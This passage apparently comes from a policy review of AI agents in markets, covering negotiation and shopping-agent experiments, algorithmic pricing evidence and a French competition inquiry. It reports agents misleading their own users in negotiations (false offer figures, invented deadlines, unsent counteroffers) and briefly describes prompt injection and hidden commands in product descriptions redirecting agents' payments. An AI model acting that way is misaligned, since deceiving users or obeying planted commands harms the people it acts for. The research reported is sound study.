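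A much larger competition also suggests that instructions affect how well agents negotiate. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports on more than 180,000 negotiations between agents with prompts from human entrants, in which warm agents consistently did better. *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* (Walsh) adds that aggressive agents sometimes won strong terms but also ended more talks without a deal. Prompt injection, which means slipping instructions to the other side's agent, could also be highly effective, so an agent's skill at negotiating may include skill at manipulation.

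In Liang and Xu's experiment, the instruction about how patient an agent should be had the largest effect on the split, explaining 90 percent of the variation that the design produced. But each agent knew the other's patience. In a real market, any user could tell an agent to claim endless patience, and the other side would have little reason to believe it.

Users can also help their agents by staying involved. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared 11,200 negotiations with and without a user the agent could consult. A language model played the user, and only one side had a user. That side's payout rose by 13.7 percent on average. It rose by 7.0 percent when the agent consulted the user before the talks but got no real input afterwards, and it did not rise when the user answered every question with a stock phrase. A short interview like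 Anthropic's may therefore capture about half of the benefit. The rest goes to people who have time to supervise their agents, at least until users on the other side supervise theirs too.

### Whether losers can tell

After the trading, Anthropic showed participants their results from all four markets without revealing which model had represented them. Participants rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. The average rating was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but the difference was not significant. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results.

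Seventeen of 28 participants preferred their Opus results, short of the 20 needed for statistical significance, but the sample was too small to show that people can't tell the difference. If 61 percent of all users preferred their Opus results, as in this sample, a group of 28 would reach 20 only about one time in six. Participants may well have noticed a small difference. Those who preferred their Haiku results were not necessarily wrong, because people care about what they get as well as what they pay. For example, one agent bought its user the exact snowboard he already owned, which a good price would hardly have made up for.

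Ordinary users are in a worse position than these participants because they see only one result. If prices for comparable items vary with a standard deviation of $10, a user would need about 260 purchases with each agent to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a $2.45 difference. A large marketplace could collect that much data in a day.

Agents may also give their users a false account of the negotiation. Pan and colleagues found that agents misled or pressured their users in 14.3 percent of games. One told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. Others invented deadlines or claimed to have sent counteroffers they had not sent. This behavior was unrelated to how well the negotiation went, so a good price does not show that the agent was honest. Users could check their agent's account if they had access to the full record of offers.

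### Baseline agents and matched opponents

The most direct response to these gaps is to guarantee everyone a decent agent. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that justice entitles every citizen to an agent of sufficient quality, even if others can buy something better. A government could run a public agent or subsidise private ones. They caution that a single provider could lock users in and weaken competition, and that governments have a mixed record with digital services. Subsidies that people can spend with any provider would avoid part of these problems.

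A guaranteed baseline agent would also leave its users at a disadvantage to people with the strongest agents. Haiku users in Project Deal had a free, competent agent and still got worse prices than Opus users. But the guarantee would be worthwhile just for reducing errors. In Liang and Xu's tests, moving from the weakest tier of agents to the middle one eliminated nearly all loss-making contracts, so a baseline agent would not need to be among the best. Caps on the strongest agents would also narrow the gap, but Sharp and colleagues note that they could hold back innovation.

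Zhu and colleagues treat a negotiation between two equally capable agents as the fair case. A marketplace could apply that standard by matching agents of similar ability, as chess sites match players, but this would limit users' choice. If half the users have strong agents and half have weak ones, matching cuts each buyer off from about half the sellers. Someone who wants the only folding bike on offer might be unable to negotiate for it because the owner's agent is stronger or weaker than their own.

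Equal ability doesn't guarantee an equal split either. When Qwen models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer got 70 percent of the gains on average, compared with 40 percent when OpenAI's models did the same. Two weak agents also lose more of the possible gains. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest tier lost 9 percent before counting the cost of delay, and the strongest lost about 1 percent. Matching agents of similar ability would protect users of weak agents from stronger opponents but leave them with less to divide. A marketplace could instead give both sides the same strong model, but then one company would know the lowest price the seller will take and the highest the buyer will pay.

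Publishing how agents perform would interfere less with trade. Sharp and colleagues suggest testing free and premium agents on the same standard tasks, which would show users a difference in performance that they cannot see in their own purchases. Providers could train their agents to do well on these tests, so a marketplace would do better to publish what each agent's users paid for comparable goods.

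## Experiments on shopping agents

Most purchases involve no negotiation. An agent reads a page of products or collects a few offers, picks one and pays. Sellers and whoever arranges the page can therefore make money from small biases in the agent's choices, such as a preference for the top row.

### What makes an agent pick a product

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues built a mock online store to measure these habits. On each visit, software shuffles the products' positions, varies their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and adds badges at random. The badges mark a product as sponsored, as the store's "Overall Pick" or as low in stock. The agent then buys one product. Since chance decides which product gets a badge, any extra sales that come with it are due to the badge rather than the product.

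The researchers fitted a logit model, like the demand formula in the pricing game, to almost 4,000 choices by each AI model. Each product $j$ gets a score:

$$U_j = \text{position}_j + \text{badges}_j + \beta_p \ln(\text{price}_j) + \beta_r\,\text{rating}_j + \beta_n \ln(\text{reviews}_j) + \theta_j$$

The term $\theta_j$ covers everything else about the product, and the chance of a purchase rises with $e^{U_j}$. For Claude Sonnet 4, the Overall Pick badge adds 1.06 to the score, which multiplies the odds of a purchase by $e^{1.06}$, or 2.9. This would raise a 10 percent chance of a sale to 24 percent. Because the model's price coefficient is −1.62, a seller that gains the badge could multiply its price by $e^{1.06/1.62}$, or 1.92, and still have the same chance of a sale as before.

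The table shows how three models respond. The first four rows give the new chance of a sale for a product that started with a 10 percent chance, and the last three give the price increase that would cancel an advantage.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price 10% higher | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| Sponsored badge | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
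| Overall Pick badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| *Price increase that cancels:* | | | |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |
| Overall Pick badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Move from second row to first | about 100% | about 100% | about 17% |

All three models prefer cheap, well-rated products with many reviews, as a sensible shopper would, and their sensitivity to price is close to earlier estimates for people. But the store controls two of the strongest influences on their choices, the order of products on the page and the Overall Pick badge. A store can therefore still steer users who shop through agents, and one that favours its own products could use the same tools on agents as it does on people.

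Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are all less likely to choose a product with a sponsored badge. The badge reduces the product's chance of being chosen about as much as a price increase of 9 to 17 percent. Advertising can still help the seller if it also moves the product from the second row to the first. The benefit of that move far outweighs the effect of the badge with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but is almost zero with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

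Users can't easily remove these tendencies with instructions. Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced its effect. Also telling them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and reduced the badge's influence, but some position bias remained. Position still affected their choices when they read a plain text list instead of a web page.

These results do not show that agents shop worse than people, because nobody tested people in the same store. Trusting a store's badge can also be reasonable, since an agent that follows an honestly awarded badge saves effort and usually gets a decent product. The danger is that the agent will follow a dishonestly awarded badge just as readily.

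### What sellers can gain from wording

Sellers can also use AI to rewrite their product descriptions. Besbes and colleagues picked one of eight products at random and had a second AI model rewrite its description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing any features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. These gains are large for a change in wording alone, since an equal share among eight products would be 12.5 percent.

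The effect varied widely around these averages. In three-quarters of the combinations of product category and model, the new description made no significant difference. In some of the rest, it greatly increased the seller's market share, by 21.8 percentage points for a mousepad with GPT-4.1 and 23.6 for a phone cover with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only one seller rewrote its description in each test. If all eight did so, they could not all gain market share, and much of the effect might cancel out.

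How often a wording wins a sale can be a misleading measure of its effect. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, offered agents two matched products, added a sentence to one and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. The price increase at that point measures what the sentence is worth. Six kinds of wording each won at least 95 percent of choices when prices were equal, but their worth ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent of the price.

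Some of this wording gives a real reason to buy a product, such as a claim that over 10,000 customers chose it, if it is true. But one of the most valuable changes added no information. It described one product with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". Most of the models in this audit are old, including GPT-4o, so the exact amounts are probably out of date. The method is still useful because it measures an agent's weakness by the extra money its user might pay.

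### Markets with agents on both sides

In *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft simulation by Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), agents have to seek out their options instead of seeing them all at once, as they would in a store. Each customer's agent has to search for businesses, ask them questions, wait for offers and pay for one. Other agents answer on behalf of the businesses, which are restaurants or building contractors. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

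A customer might want empanadas at a restaurant with free parking. An order that includes everything the customer wants is worth $V$, twice the average price of the requested items. An order that misses anything is worth nothing. The customer's gain is therefore

$$U = V \times F - P$$

where $F$ is 1 if the order fits and 0 if it does not, and $P$ is the price paid.

With ordinary keyword search, agents running on the leading models got better results for their customers than choosing at random among businesses with the right menu, or choosing the cheapest of these without checking for parking. When Bansal and colleagues gave each agent the three best matches directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. This supports the argument that agents can make markets more efficient if the search works.

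When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably hurt its performance. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its customers' results.

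One cause may be that agents rarely waited for a second offer. Across the models, the first offer won between 60 and 100 percent of the time, while the third almost never won. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Even GPT-4.1, the least affected model, chose the first contractor's offer 60 percent of the time and the third's 13 percent, a ratio of 4.5.

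This habit could give fast businesses power over prices. An agent that accepts any offer with some gain for its user would accept a price almost twice the average in this market, because the order is worth about that much to the customer. A competitor whose lower offer arrived a few seconds later would lose the sale. The simulated businesses did not learn to exploit this, so the experiment does not show how far prices would rise. It also does not show how much cheaper a later offer would have to be for an agent to prefer it, which a test like Buecheler and colleagues' could measure. A marketplace could remove the advantage of speed by holding all offers for a minute and delivering them together.

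### Biases that newer models have lost

Newer models have largely stopped making obvious mistakes. Besbes and colleagues report that agents have become better at choosing the right product when one is clearly the best. In Microsoft's market, Bansal and colleagues had some businesses add fake awards, invented reviews or hidden commands to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored nearly all of these, while GPT-4o and two small open models often paid the businesses that used them, and hidden commands sometimes sent every payment to those businesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted the fake awards and reviews but was somewhat vulnerable to the strongest commands.

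The evidence is mixed on whether an option's position in a list affects agents' choices. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among three identical businesses in Microsoft's search results, whatever their order. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most language models showed little preference for particular positions in a list of 48, and people showed more. But Besbes and colleagues found position effects in Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. These models were also less likely to choose sponsored products and more likely to choose the store's picks.

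Differences in reasoning effort may explain part of the disagreement. Wadi and Ma (2026) find in *Does Rank Still Matter?* that position affects agents' final choices mostly when the agents run at low reasoning effort. A provider that reduces reasoning to save money may therefore bring back a position bias that the same model does not show at a higher setting. The paper also finds that agents inspect more products than people do but are most likely to skip those in the middle of a list.

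Agents' choices also depend on whether they see all the evidence together. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gave ten models documents that supported right or wrong answers. When the models received all the documents in full at once, the order had no detectable effect on nine of them. When they had to search for and open documents themselves, nine were 8 to 66 percentage points more likely to adopt the wrong answer if the document supporting it came first. The preference for first offers fits this pattern, since offers also arrive one at a time. Agents may have become good at comparing the options they have already seen without learning when to keep looking for others.

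### A platform and sellers that learn

Sellers and platforms can learn to profit from an agent's biases by trial and error, without understanding them. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a platform and six sellers that each learn by Q-learning. The platform decides how much its ranking depends on quality and how much on sellers' payments, which products get a badge, and whether to display a decoy, an unattractive option that makes another product look better. Each seller decides how much to bid for a high position and how aggressively to tune its description.

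The simulation uses no language model. A formula scores each product on quality and price, adds bonuses for position, badges, tuned descriptions and decoys, and turns the scores into purchase probabilities. Affonso chose the size of the bonuses to match earlier measurements, including those from the mock store. The formula allows 100 markets to be run for 20,000 rounds each, but the agent never learns, and neither its provider nor its user responds to a bad purchase.

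The table shows average consumer surplus, measured as the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

| Who learns | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (ranking by quality, honest descriptions) | 0.303 | – |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

Adding the two separate effects would predict a loss of 17.4 percent. The actual loss is more than double that.

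Suppose an agent uses the same kind of formula to choose between a good product and a bad one. The good product's score is 0.5 higher on its merits, the top position adds 1, and a tuned description adds another 0.5, but only at the top, where the agent's attention is greatest. If the platform ranks by quality, the agent picks the good product 82 percent of the time, or 88 percent once the seller at the top tunes its description. If the platform sells the top position to the bad product's seller, the agent picks the good product only 38 percent of the time, and tuning reduces this to 27 percent. Tuned descriptions favor whichever product is at the top, so whether they help or hurt the user depends on how the platform ranks products.

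In the full simulation, tuning increased consumer surplus by 7 to 9 percent as long as quality counted for at least a third of the ranking. When the ranking depended only on payments, tuning cut the surplus by 69 percent. Position bias was by far the most important weakness, causing a 29 percent loss by itself. Without this bias, tuned descriptions left consumers better off.

Affonso calls this "vertical tacit collusion" because platforms and sellers operate at different levels of the market. It only loosely resembles ordinary tacit collusion. Neither side punishes the other, and each profits from the agent's biases whatever the other does, so tests for enforcement would find none. The sellers also don't choose their prices. Users are harmed because they get worse products for their money.

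The size of the loss depends on a bias that some newer agents may no longer have. The position bonus reflects models from 2025, and Affonso reports that the effect disappears when the agent has no biases. A provider could also shuffle the search results several times and have its agent choose from each version, to check whether its choice depends on their order. That protects users only if the provider is independent of the platform, because a platform that also supplies the agent has less reason to correct a bias that earns it money.

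### Fees that only some buyers escape

Sellers can also respond to agents by changing their prices, which could hurt buyers who have no agent. In the hidden-fee example, buyers without agents paid more as more buyers used them. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) tested this prediction in a simulated car-rental market where language models play the renters, their assistants and six rental companies.

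The companies charge about $70 a day for a car that costs them $80 and make up the difference through two fees. Renters pay up to $15 if they return the car without refuelling, and up to $12 for a package of extras that the company adds automatically but the renter can cancel online. An assistant can cancel the extras but cannot fill the tank, so delegation can avoid only the second fee.

Half of the 200 renters receive an assistant, and a tenth never get one. Huang and Xiao run copies of each market with and without assistants, and with companies that either adapt or keep their old prices. The renters and their daily plans are identical in every copy, so comparing the copies separates the effect of the assistants from the effect of the companies' responses.

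With prices fixed, assistants that could act for their users saved them $13.70 per rental day. After the rental companies adapted, the saving fell to $8.70. Cheaper rentals accounted for $5.00 of this, and the other $3.70 came from renters who would otherwise have failed to book a car and taken a $120 taxi. The $3.70 may not apply to human users, because it depends on how often a language model playing a renter fails to finish a booking. Human users might therefore save closer to $5.

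The companies recovered about 55 percent of their lost fee income by raising the daily rate by $4.40, though the margin of error on the 55 percent is wide. They also reduced the fees, and many stopped charging them. Renters without assistants therefore paid a higher rate but less in fees, and their total spending rose by only $0.38 a day (95 percent interval −$0.56 to $1.32). The first ten markets had shown a small but statistically significant increase of $1.71, which disappeared when Huang and Xiao added twenty more markets.

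Other versions of the market gave different answers.

| Market | Fees per day before assistants | Change for renters without assistants | Clearly different from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renters follow fixed rules and don't read the terms | $14.60 | +$5.60 | No |
| Everyone follows fixed rules | $12.70 | +$3.60 | Yes |
| Main simulation | $12.70 | +$0.40 | No |
| A different AI model in every role | $2 to $6 | −$4.70 | Yes |

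The harm to renters without assistants tended to be larger where fees started high. The harm also depended on which model ran the companies. When Huang and Xiao replaced only that model, 87 percent of the companies' offers came without fees. In another test, they let the companies' pricing software set the fees, and the share of fee-free offers rose from 19 to 89 percent. This also cut what assistants saved their users over the whole run from $10.40 to $5.10, because fewer fees were left to avoid.

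The reassuring main result depends on customers who read the terms unusually often. The simulated renters read them on 82 percent of days, while field studies of software buyers found that at most 1 percent open the licence. Real renters may be closer to the first row of the table, where the estimated burden was highest but also very uncertain. The experiment is evidence that the hidden-fee prediction can fail, but weaker evidence that it usually will.

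Companies can also respond by obstructing assistants. Renters cancelled the extras in time on 36 percent of rentals by themselves and on 97 percent with an assistant that could act for them. When the company accepted cancellations only by phone, the share with an assistant fell to 13 percent. A rule requiring companies to let customers cancel the way they signed up would protect most of the benefit.

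### When everyone's agent wants the same thing

Besbes and colleagues found that agents often concentrated their purchases on a few products and never bought others. An update to the model could reshuffle market shares even though the products had not changed. A seller that depends on one provider's users could suddenly lose much of its business without being able to tell why.

Concentrated demand can also support higher prices. In the model fitted to the mock store's data, a seller with market share $s$ loses about $\beta(1-s)$ percent of its sales when it raises its price by 1 percent, where $\beta$ is the size of the price coefficient. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, $\beta$ is 2.19, so a seller with a tiny share would earn the most by charging 1.84 times its cost, and one with a quarter of the market by charging 2.56 times its cost. These multiples extrapolate a simple model well beyond the prices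 it was fitted to, but the direction of the effect is clear. The seller of a product that agents favour can charge more, even without collusion or a large agent provider.

In *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) expect agents' demand to be more uniform than people's because models learn from overlapping data and tend to reproduce average preferences. Instructions can restore some variety, as they did in Imas and colleagues' car negotiations, but when a user asks only for "good headphones", the choice depends on the model's default preferences.

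Uniform choices do harm when they spread the same mistake. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that many decision makers who adopt the same algorithm can end up worse off, even when it is more accurate than any alternative each of them has. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two firms that each hire a quarter of all applicants. Half the applicants are highly productive. The firms can screen CVs or cover letters, which are equally informative but contain unrelated errors. If both firms screen CVs, 69 percent of the people they hire are highly productive. If one screens CVs and the other screens letters, the share is 73 percent, because one firm may still hire a good applicant whom the other overlooks.

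The same example can reproduce the surprising part of the 2021 result. Suppose both firms switch to a new test whose errors are 10 percent smaller than those of CVs or letters. Then only 71 percent of their hires are highly productive, a smaller share than when they used two less accurate sources. In a shopping market, a good new product is like the overlooked applicant, and it finds no buyers if every agent misjudges it in the same way.

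Agents might avoid this if they could deliberately choose differently from each other. Ballestero and colleagues asked people and 16 language models open questions, such as to name a city. Some had to give the same answer as an unseen partner, and others a different one. Two copies of the same model matched 72 percent of the time when they were supposed to, compared with 31 percent for two people. But they also matched 27 percent of the time when they were supposed to differ, compared with 4 percent for people. The models often explained correctly that they should pick something obscure, but both copies picked the same obscure answer.

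Pairing different models reduced the overlap, but not to the human level. Having a model write a long list of answers and pick one at random also helped. The models' skill at matching is worrying in pricing because it could help sellers that cannot communicate settle on the same high price.

Markets can also correct early concentration. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated 50 firms whose agents choose among 20 trucking companies every day for 30 days. Each agent ranks three companies, and its load goes to the first one with space. On the first day, up to 38 of the 50 agents put the same company first. The agents ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all favoured the same company when given the same set of trucking companies.

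The favourite company could not carry everything agents asked it to, so its price rose. Each company's price changes daily by a tenth of the gap between demand and capacity, measured as a share of capacity. If a company with room for 50 tons gets requests for 200, its price rises by 30 percent in a day. Agents then tried cheaper companies, including new ones with no ratings, and the new companies built up accurate ratings within the month. They avoided a problem economists have worried about, in which newcomers without ratings never get the first customer they need to earn one.

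How much concentration remained depended on the platform's rules. With OpenAI's and Google's models, it rose steeply when each agent saw 15 companies instead of 10, because longer lists were more likely to include the same favourites. With Anthropic's models, it stayed about the same. Neither splitting the agents among the three providers nor shuffling the lists had a clearly detectable effect. Showing how much space each company had left that day was the only change that clearly worked. It cut concentration by a third and doubled the shippers' surplus.

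A simple rule that scored every company by the same formula also produced strong concentration, so the agents' agreement was not necessarily a mistake. The simulation cannot show whether it was, because a company's reliability affected its ratings but not its deliveries. The simulated market's self-correction also depended on trucks filling up. A maker of software or toothpaste can serve nearly every customer, so early favourites in those markets may last much longer.

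## Evidence from real markets

Firms used software to set prices years before language models could shop or negotiate. The best field evidence on automated pricing therefore concerns older programs, which follow fixed rules or learn from past sales and rivals' prices. This evidence can show whether these programs have weakened competition, but not how often language-model agents would do the same.

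### Petrol stations in Germany

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The stations must report every price change to a central database, so the researchers could follow prices almost continuously, but they had to infer which stations had bought the software.

A station that switches to pricing software usually behaves differently afterward. For each station, Assad and colleagues looked for an abrupt, lasting shift in three measures: the number of price changes per day, their average size, and how quickly the station responded to a nearby rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the three measures shifted at about the same time. Many of these shifts fell around the middle of 2017, when the software was spreading, which supports the method.

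Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy software just when its local market is changing for other reasons. Assad and colleagues therefore relied on adoption decisions made at brand headquarters. When a brand adopts the software across its network, each of its stations becomes more likely to use it, for reasons largely unrelated to local conditions.

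The first version of the study, from 2020, estimated that margins rose by about 9 percent on average. They did not rise at stations without a local rival. In markets with two stations, margins rose by 28 percent when both adopted, but did not rise when only one did. For a station that earns 8 cents on a litre, a 28 percent increase adds 2.2 cents, or about 1.10 euros on a 50-litre tank.

Margins rose only when both rivals adopted the software, which suggests that it made them compete less hard with each other. If it had raised margins simply by forecasting demand better, stations with no rivals and lone adopters should have gained too. Margins took about a year to start rising, which would fit algorithms that slowly learned not to undercut, though managers may also have been learning how to set the algorithms.

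The finding fits less well with Brown and MacKay's theory of faster software, in which one fast seller can be enough to raise prices. But that theory requires the other seller to be slow, and the stations without software may not have been slow enough.

Nobody could force a German station to cut its price and watch its rival respond, as Tran and Yu did with simulated sellers, so the study does not show whether the software punished price cuts. Two stations may also have bought the same program, in which case the vendor could have linked their pricing, as the US government alleged of RealPage, a company whose software helps landlords set rents. The study is strong evidence that automated pricing can soften competition between neighbouring sellers, but much weaker evidence of how it does so.

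### Repricing on Amazon

Simple rules can also keep prices up. On Amazon's marketplace, independent sellers often offer the same product, and Amazon features one offer as the default. Many sellers use repricing software, which might undercut the cheapest rival by a few cents but never go below a floor the seller sets. Two programs with such rules should quickly drive the price down to one of the floors.

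Musolff (2022), in *Algorithmic Pricing Facilitates Tacit Collusion*, found that sellers keep undercutting from driving prices down by having their software return to a high price from time to time, often at night. A rival's program set to stay just below the cheapest competitor then raises its price too, and the undercutting starts again from that higher price.

Suppose two sellers each have a price floor of $12. If one of them resets to $20 every night and undercutting lowers the price by 25 cents an hour, the price has fallen only to $14 by the next reset. Buyers pay about $17 on average instead of $12. The seller that resets loses some sales briefly, at an hour when few people are shopping.

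For these programs, a person had to notice how rivals' software would respond and write the reset into the rule. A language-model agent might not need that help. The one that Bichler and colleagues paired with a simple script reached the maximum price just by matching the script.

Some field evidence also supports Brown and MacKay's theory. They collected hourly prices of allergy drugs from five large online US retailers and found that those with faster pricing technology charged less than slower ones for the same products. In a simulation based on these data, pricing algorithms raised average prices by about 5 percent. That estimate depends on their model of competition, whereas the German study compares markets before and after adoption.

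### Three providers with most of the audience

Whether a few agent providers could gain power over prices depends first on how many users each has. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, examined this in an inquiry that drew about 40 contributions from companies and others. According to its *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84 percent of the world market for AI agents in May 2026.

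The authority took this figure from a press article about data from Sensor Tower, which measures app and website use. TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?* gives the shares in Sensor Tower's data for the same month as 46.4 percent for ChatGPT, 27.7 percent for Gemini and 10.3 percent for Claude, a total of 84.4 percent. The usual index of concentration, the sum of the squared shares, is just over 3,000 for these three alone. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

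These are shares of the audience for general-purpose AI assistants, which includes people who only want help with an essay or some code. They don't show how much anyone buys, so a provider with a tenth of the audience could have a much larger or smaller share of the shopping. The 84 percent is a reasonable guide to which companies could one day pool many buyers, but it doesn't measure buyer power.

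The leader is also losing market share. ChatGPT first held less than half the market in a period that included May 2026. Google said that Gemini's monthly users had grown from 400 million to more than 900 million in a year, and Sensor Tower reported that Claude's share of the American audience had more than tripled. So far the market has not tipped toward the largest agent, as it would have if size alone attracted users, but it could still tip toward a different one.

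### Easy to enter, hard to grow

A new company can launch an agent without training its own model. It can pay to use another company's model over the internet, or download one that its developer has published. The Autorité de la concurrence found that this makes it much easier to start offering agents than to start training models, although a company that rents its model depends heavily on the supplier, which may well be a competitor.

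Growing is harder, mainly because established companies can put their agents in front of people who already use their other products. Microsoft builds Copilot into its office software, Google builds Gemini into Android, and Meta builds its assistant into WhatsApp, where the European Commission has intervened to restore access for rival assistants. A deal to appear in another company's product does not always work. OpenAI arranged for Apple to include ChatGPT in Siri in 2024 and, according to press reports, was disappointed by how little exposure this brought. Google has since agreed to supply models for a new version of Siri.

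Each additional user also costs money. The opinion includes an estimate, reported by the marketing trade publication PPC Land, that a complex agent task cost an average of $1.20 in 2026, while a single chatbot answer cost 4 cents in 2023. If a shopping task costs close to $1.20, an agent that saves its user 50 cents on toothpaste is not worth running, and a provider that offers it for free needs another source of income.

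OpenAI and Anthropic are the main counterexamples. Neither began with a phone system, a search engine or a messaging service, and both are now among the three largest providers. People also often use several agents. But an agent that has learned its user's habits over a year is hard to replace, because the user can't easily move that history to another agent. The authority wants companies to make such transfers possible.

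### How much shopping passes through agents

A provider also needs a large share of a seller's customers before it can bargain with that seller. In France, agents directly send less than 5 percent of online shops' traffic. According to an English summary of the opinion, the Autorité de la concurrence's *AI agents*, this share could reach 20 to 25 percent by 2030. That projection comes from companies that answered the authority's consultation, and the authority made no forecast of its own.

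If OpenAI's share of shopping referrals matched its share of the global audience, it would send a French shop at most about 2.3 percent of its visitors today, and 9 to 12 percent in 2030. In Agranat and Gal's example of pooled bargaining, one agent has 25 percent of the buyers at Target. Even together, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would send the French shop only 17 to 21 percent of its visitors in 2030.

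But referrals could understate an agent's influence. A shopper who asks ChatGPT which headphones to buy and then types in the shop's address does not count as agent traffic. People already use other AI products to get a site's information without visiting it. PPC Land describes a randomised experiment with more than a thousand Chrome users in which the AI summaries above Google's search results cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8 percent.

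Referrals overstate how much people delegate to agents, because most of these visitors still decide for themselves. When the authority published its opinion in July 2026, no agent available to the French public could complete a purchase. American retailers had started selling through agents earlier, with mixed results. Walmart's customers reportedly completed purchases inside ChatGPT only a third as often as when a link took them to Walmart's own site.

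Earlier intermediaries give reason to doubt that agents will soon come between shops and nearly all their customers. Search engines and price comparison sites have existed for decades, yet in the first half of 2024 about 48 percent of visitors to French online shops came directly and about 39 percent came from unpaid search results. The companies that answered the consultation expect people to delegate cheap, routine purchases and travel first. If they are right, an agent could become important to a hotel or a detergent maker long before it handles a large share of all shopping.

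### Early signs of steering

Providers have begun to earn money from sellers. OpenAI started testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States early in 2026. It first charged $60 to show an advertisement a thousand times, but by April the price had fallen to $25. Advertisers can also pay $3 to $5 per click. If one click in 20 leads to a sale, each sale costs the advertiser $60 to $100, which is too much for a bookshop, though a laptop seller might afford it.

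Not every provider has followed. Perplexity, which makes an AI search service and a browser, dropped its own advertising tests because it feared losing users' trust. Anthropic announced that Claude would carry no advertising. Users who dislike paid influence therefore have alternatives for now, which limits how much of it any one provider can introduce.

OpenAI says advertisements do not affect ChatGPT's answers because a separate system displays the advertisements. Another provider told the Autorité de la concurrence the same about its own agent. The authority heard no comparable assurance about commercial partnerships, which are harder for users to notice because they carry no label. It also received warnings about a new format in which clicking on an advertisement opens a conversation with the advertiser. Users could easily mistake the advertiser's offers for the agent's advice.

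### What ChatGPT and Gemini read before they recommend

The authority also ran its own test from 20 to 30 May 2026. It put 350 questions from imagined shoppers to both ChatGPT and Gemini: 100 on electronics, 100 on household appliances, 100 on transport and 50 on hotels. It followed each electronics and appliance question with a request for offers and prices from French retailers, so each agent received 550 questions. An AI model wrote the questions and people checked them.

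The authority then logged the websites each agent consulted. The table lists some of the leading sites and the number of questions for which each agent consulted them. A dash means the site was not among that agent's ten most consulted.

| Site | ChatGPT, first questions (350) | Gemini, first questions (350) | ChatGPT, follow-ups (200) | Gemini, follow-ups (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit (discussion forum) | 306 | – | 171 | – |
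| Wikipedia | 112 | – | 53 | – |
| YouTube | 30 | 68 | – | – |
| Idealo (price comparison) | – | 41 | 32 | 174 |
| Cdiscount (retailer) | – | 66 | – | 125 |
| Fnac (retailer) | – | – | 53 | 99 |
| Boulanger (retailer) | – | 44 | 47 | 87 |

When asked for prices, Gemini consulted Idealo for 87 percent of the products, while ChatGPT did so for 16 percent. Gemini also ran more than six searches per follow-up question, while ChatGPT ran four. This suggests that Gemini compared prices more widely, but the published results do not include the prices either agent found.

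The differences slightly reduce the concern about monoculture, since agents that read different sites are less likely to share mistakes, but everyone who uses the same provider still shares its sources. The range of sources also depended on the product. ChatGPT cited only 42 different sites for 100 questions about transport, but 152 for 50 questions about hotels.

The source each agent used most for first questions had a business connection to its provider. Google owns YouTube, and OpenAI has had an agreement with Reddit since 2024. This does not prove self-preferencing, because both sites contain a lot of discussion of products, and an agreement may simply make a site easier for an agent to read. But ChatGPT's users would have had trouble noticing the connection, because it cited Reddit in only 2 answers to the 350 first questions. Citations are therefore a poor guide to what shaped a recommendation.

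The authority warns that its results are not statistically significant. It accessed both agents through their developer APIs, and the consumer versions may behave differently. Gemini's website, for example, seems to draw on more of Google's own services. The method will also become outdated once agents read shops' catalogues directly instead of searching the web. The published analysis concerns sources, so it doesn't show which products the agents favoured or whether users would have overpaid.

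### Amazon v. Perplexity

Agents also need access to sellers. Amazon has tried to deny it to some of them, first in court and then by blocking them.

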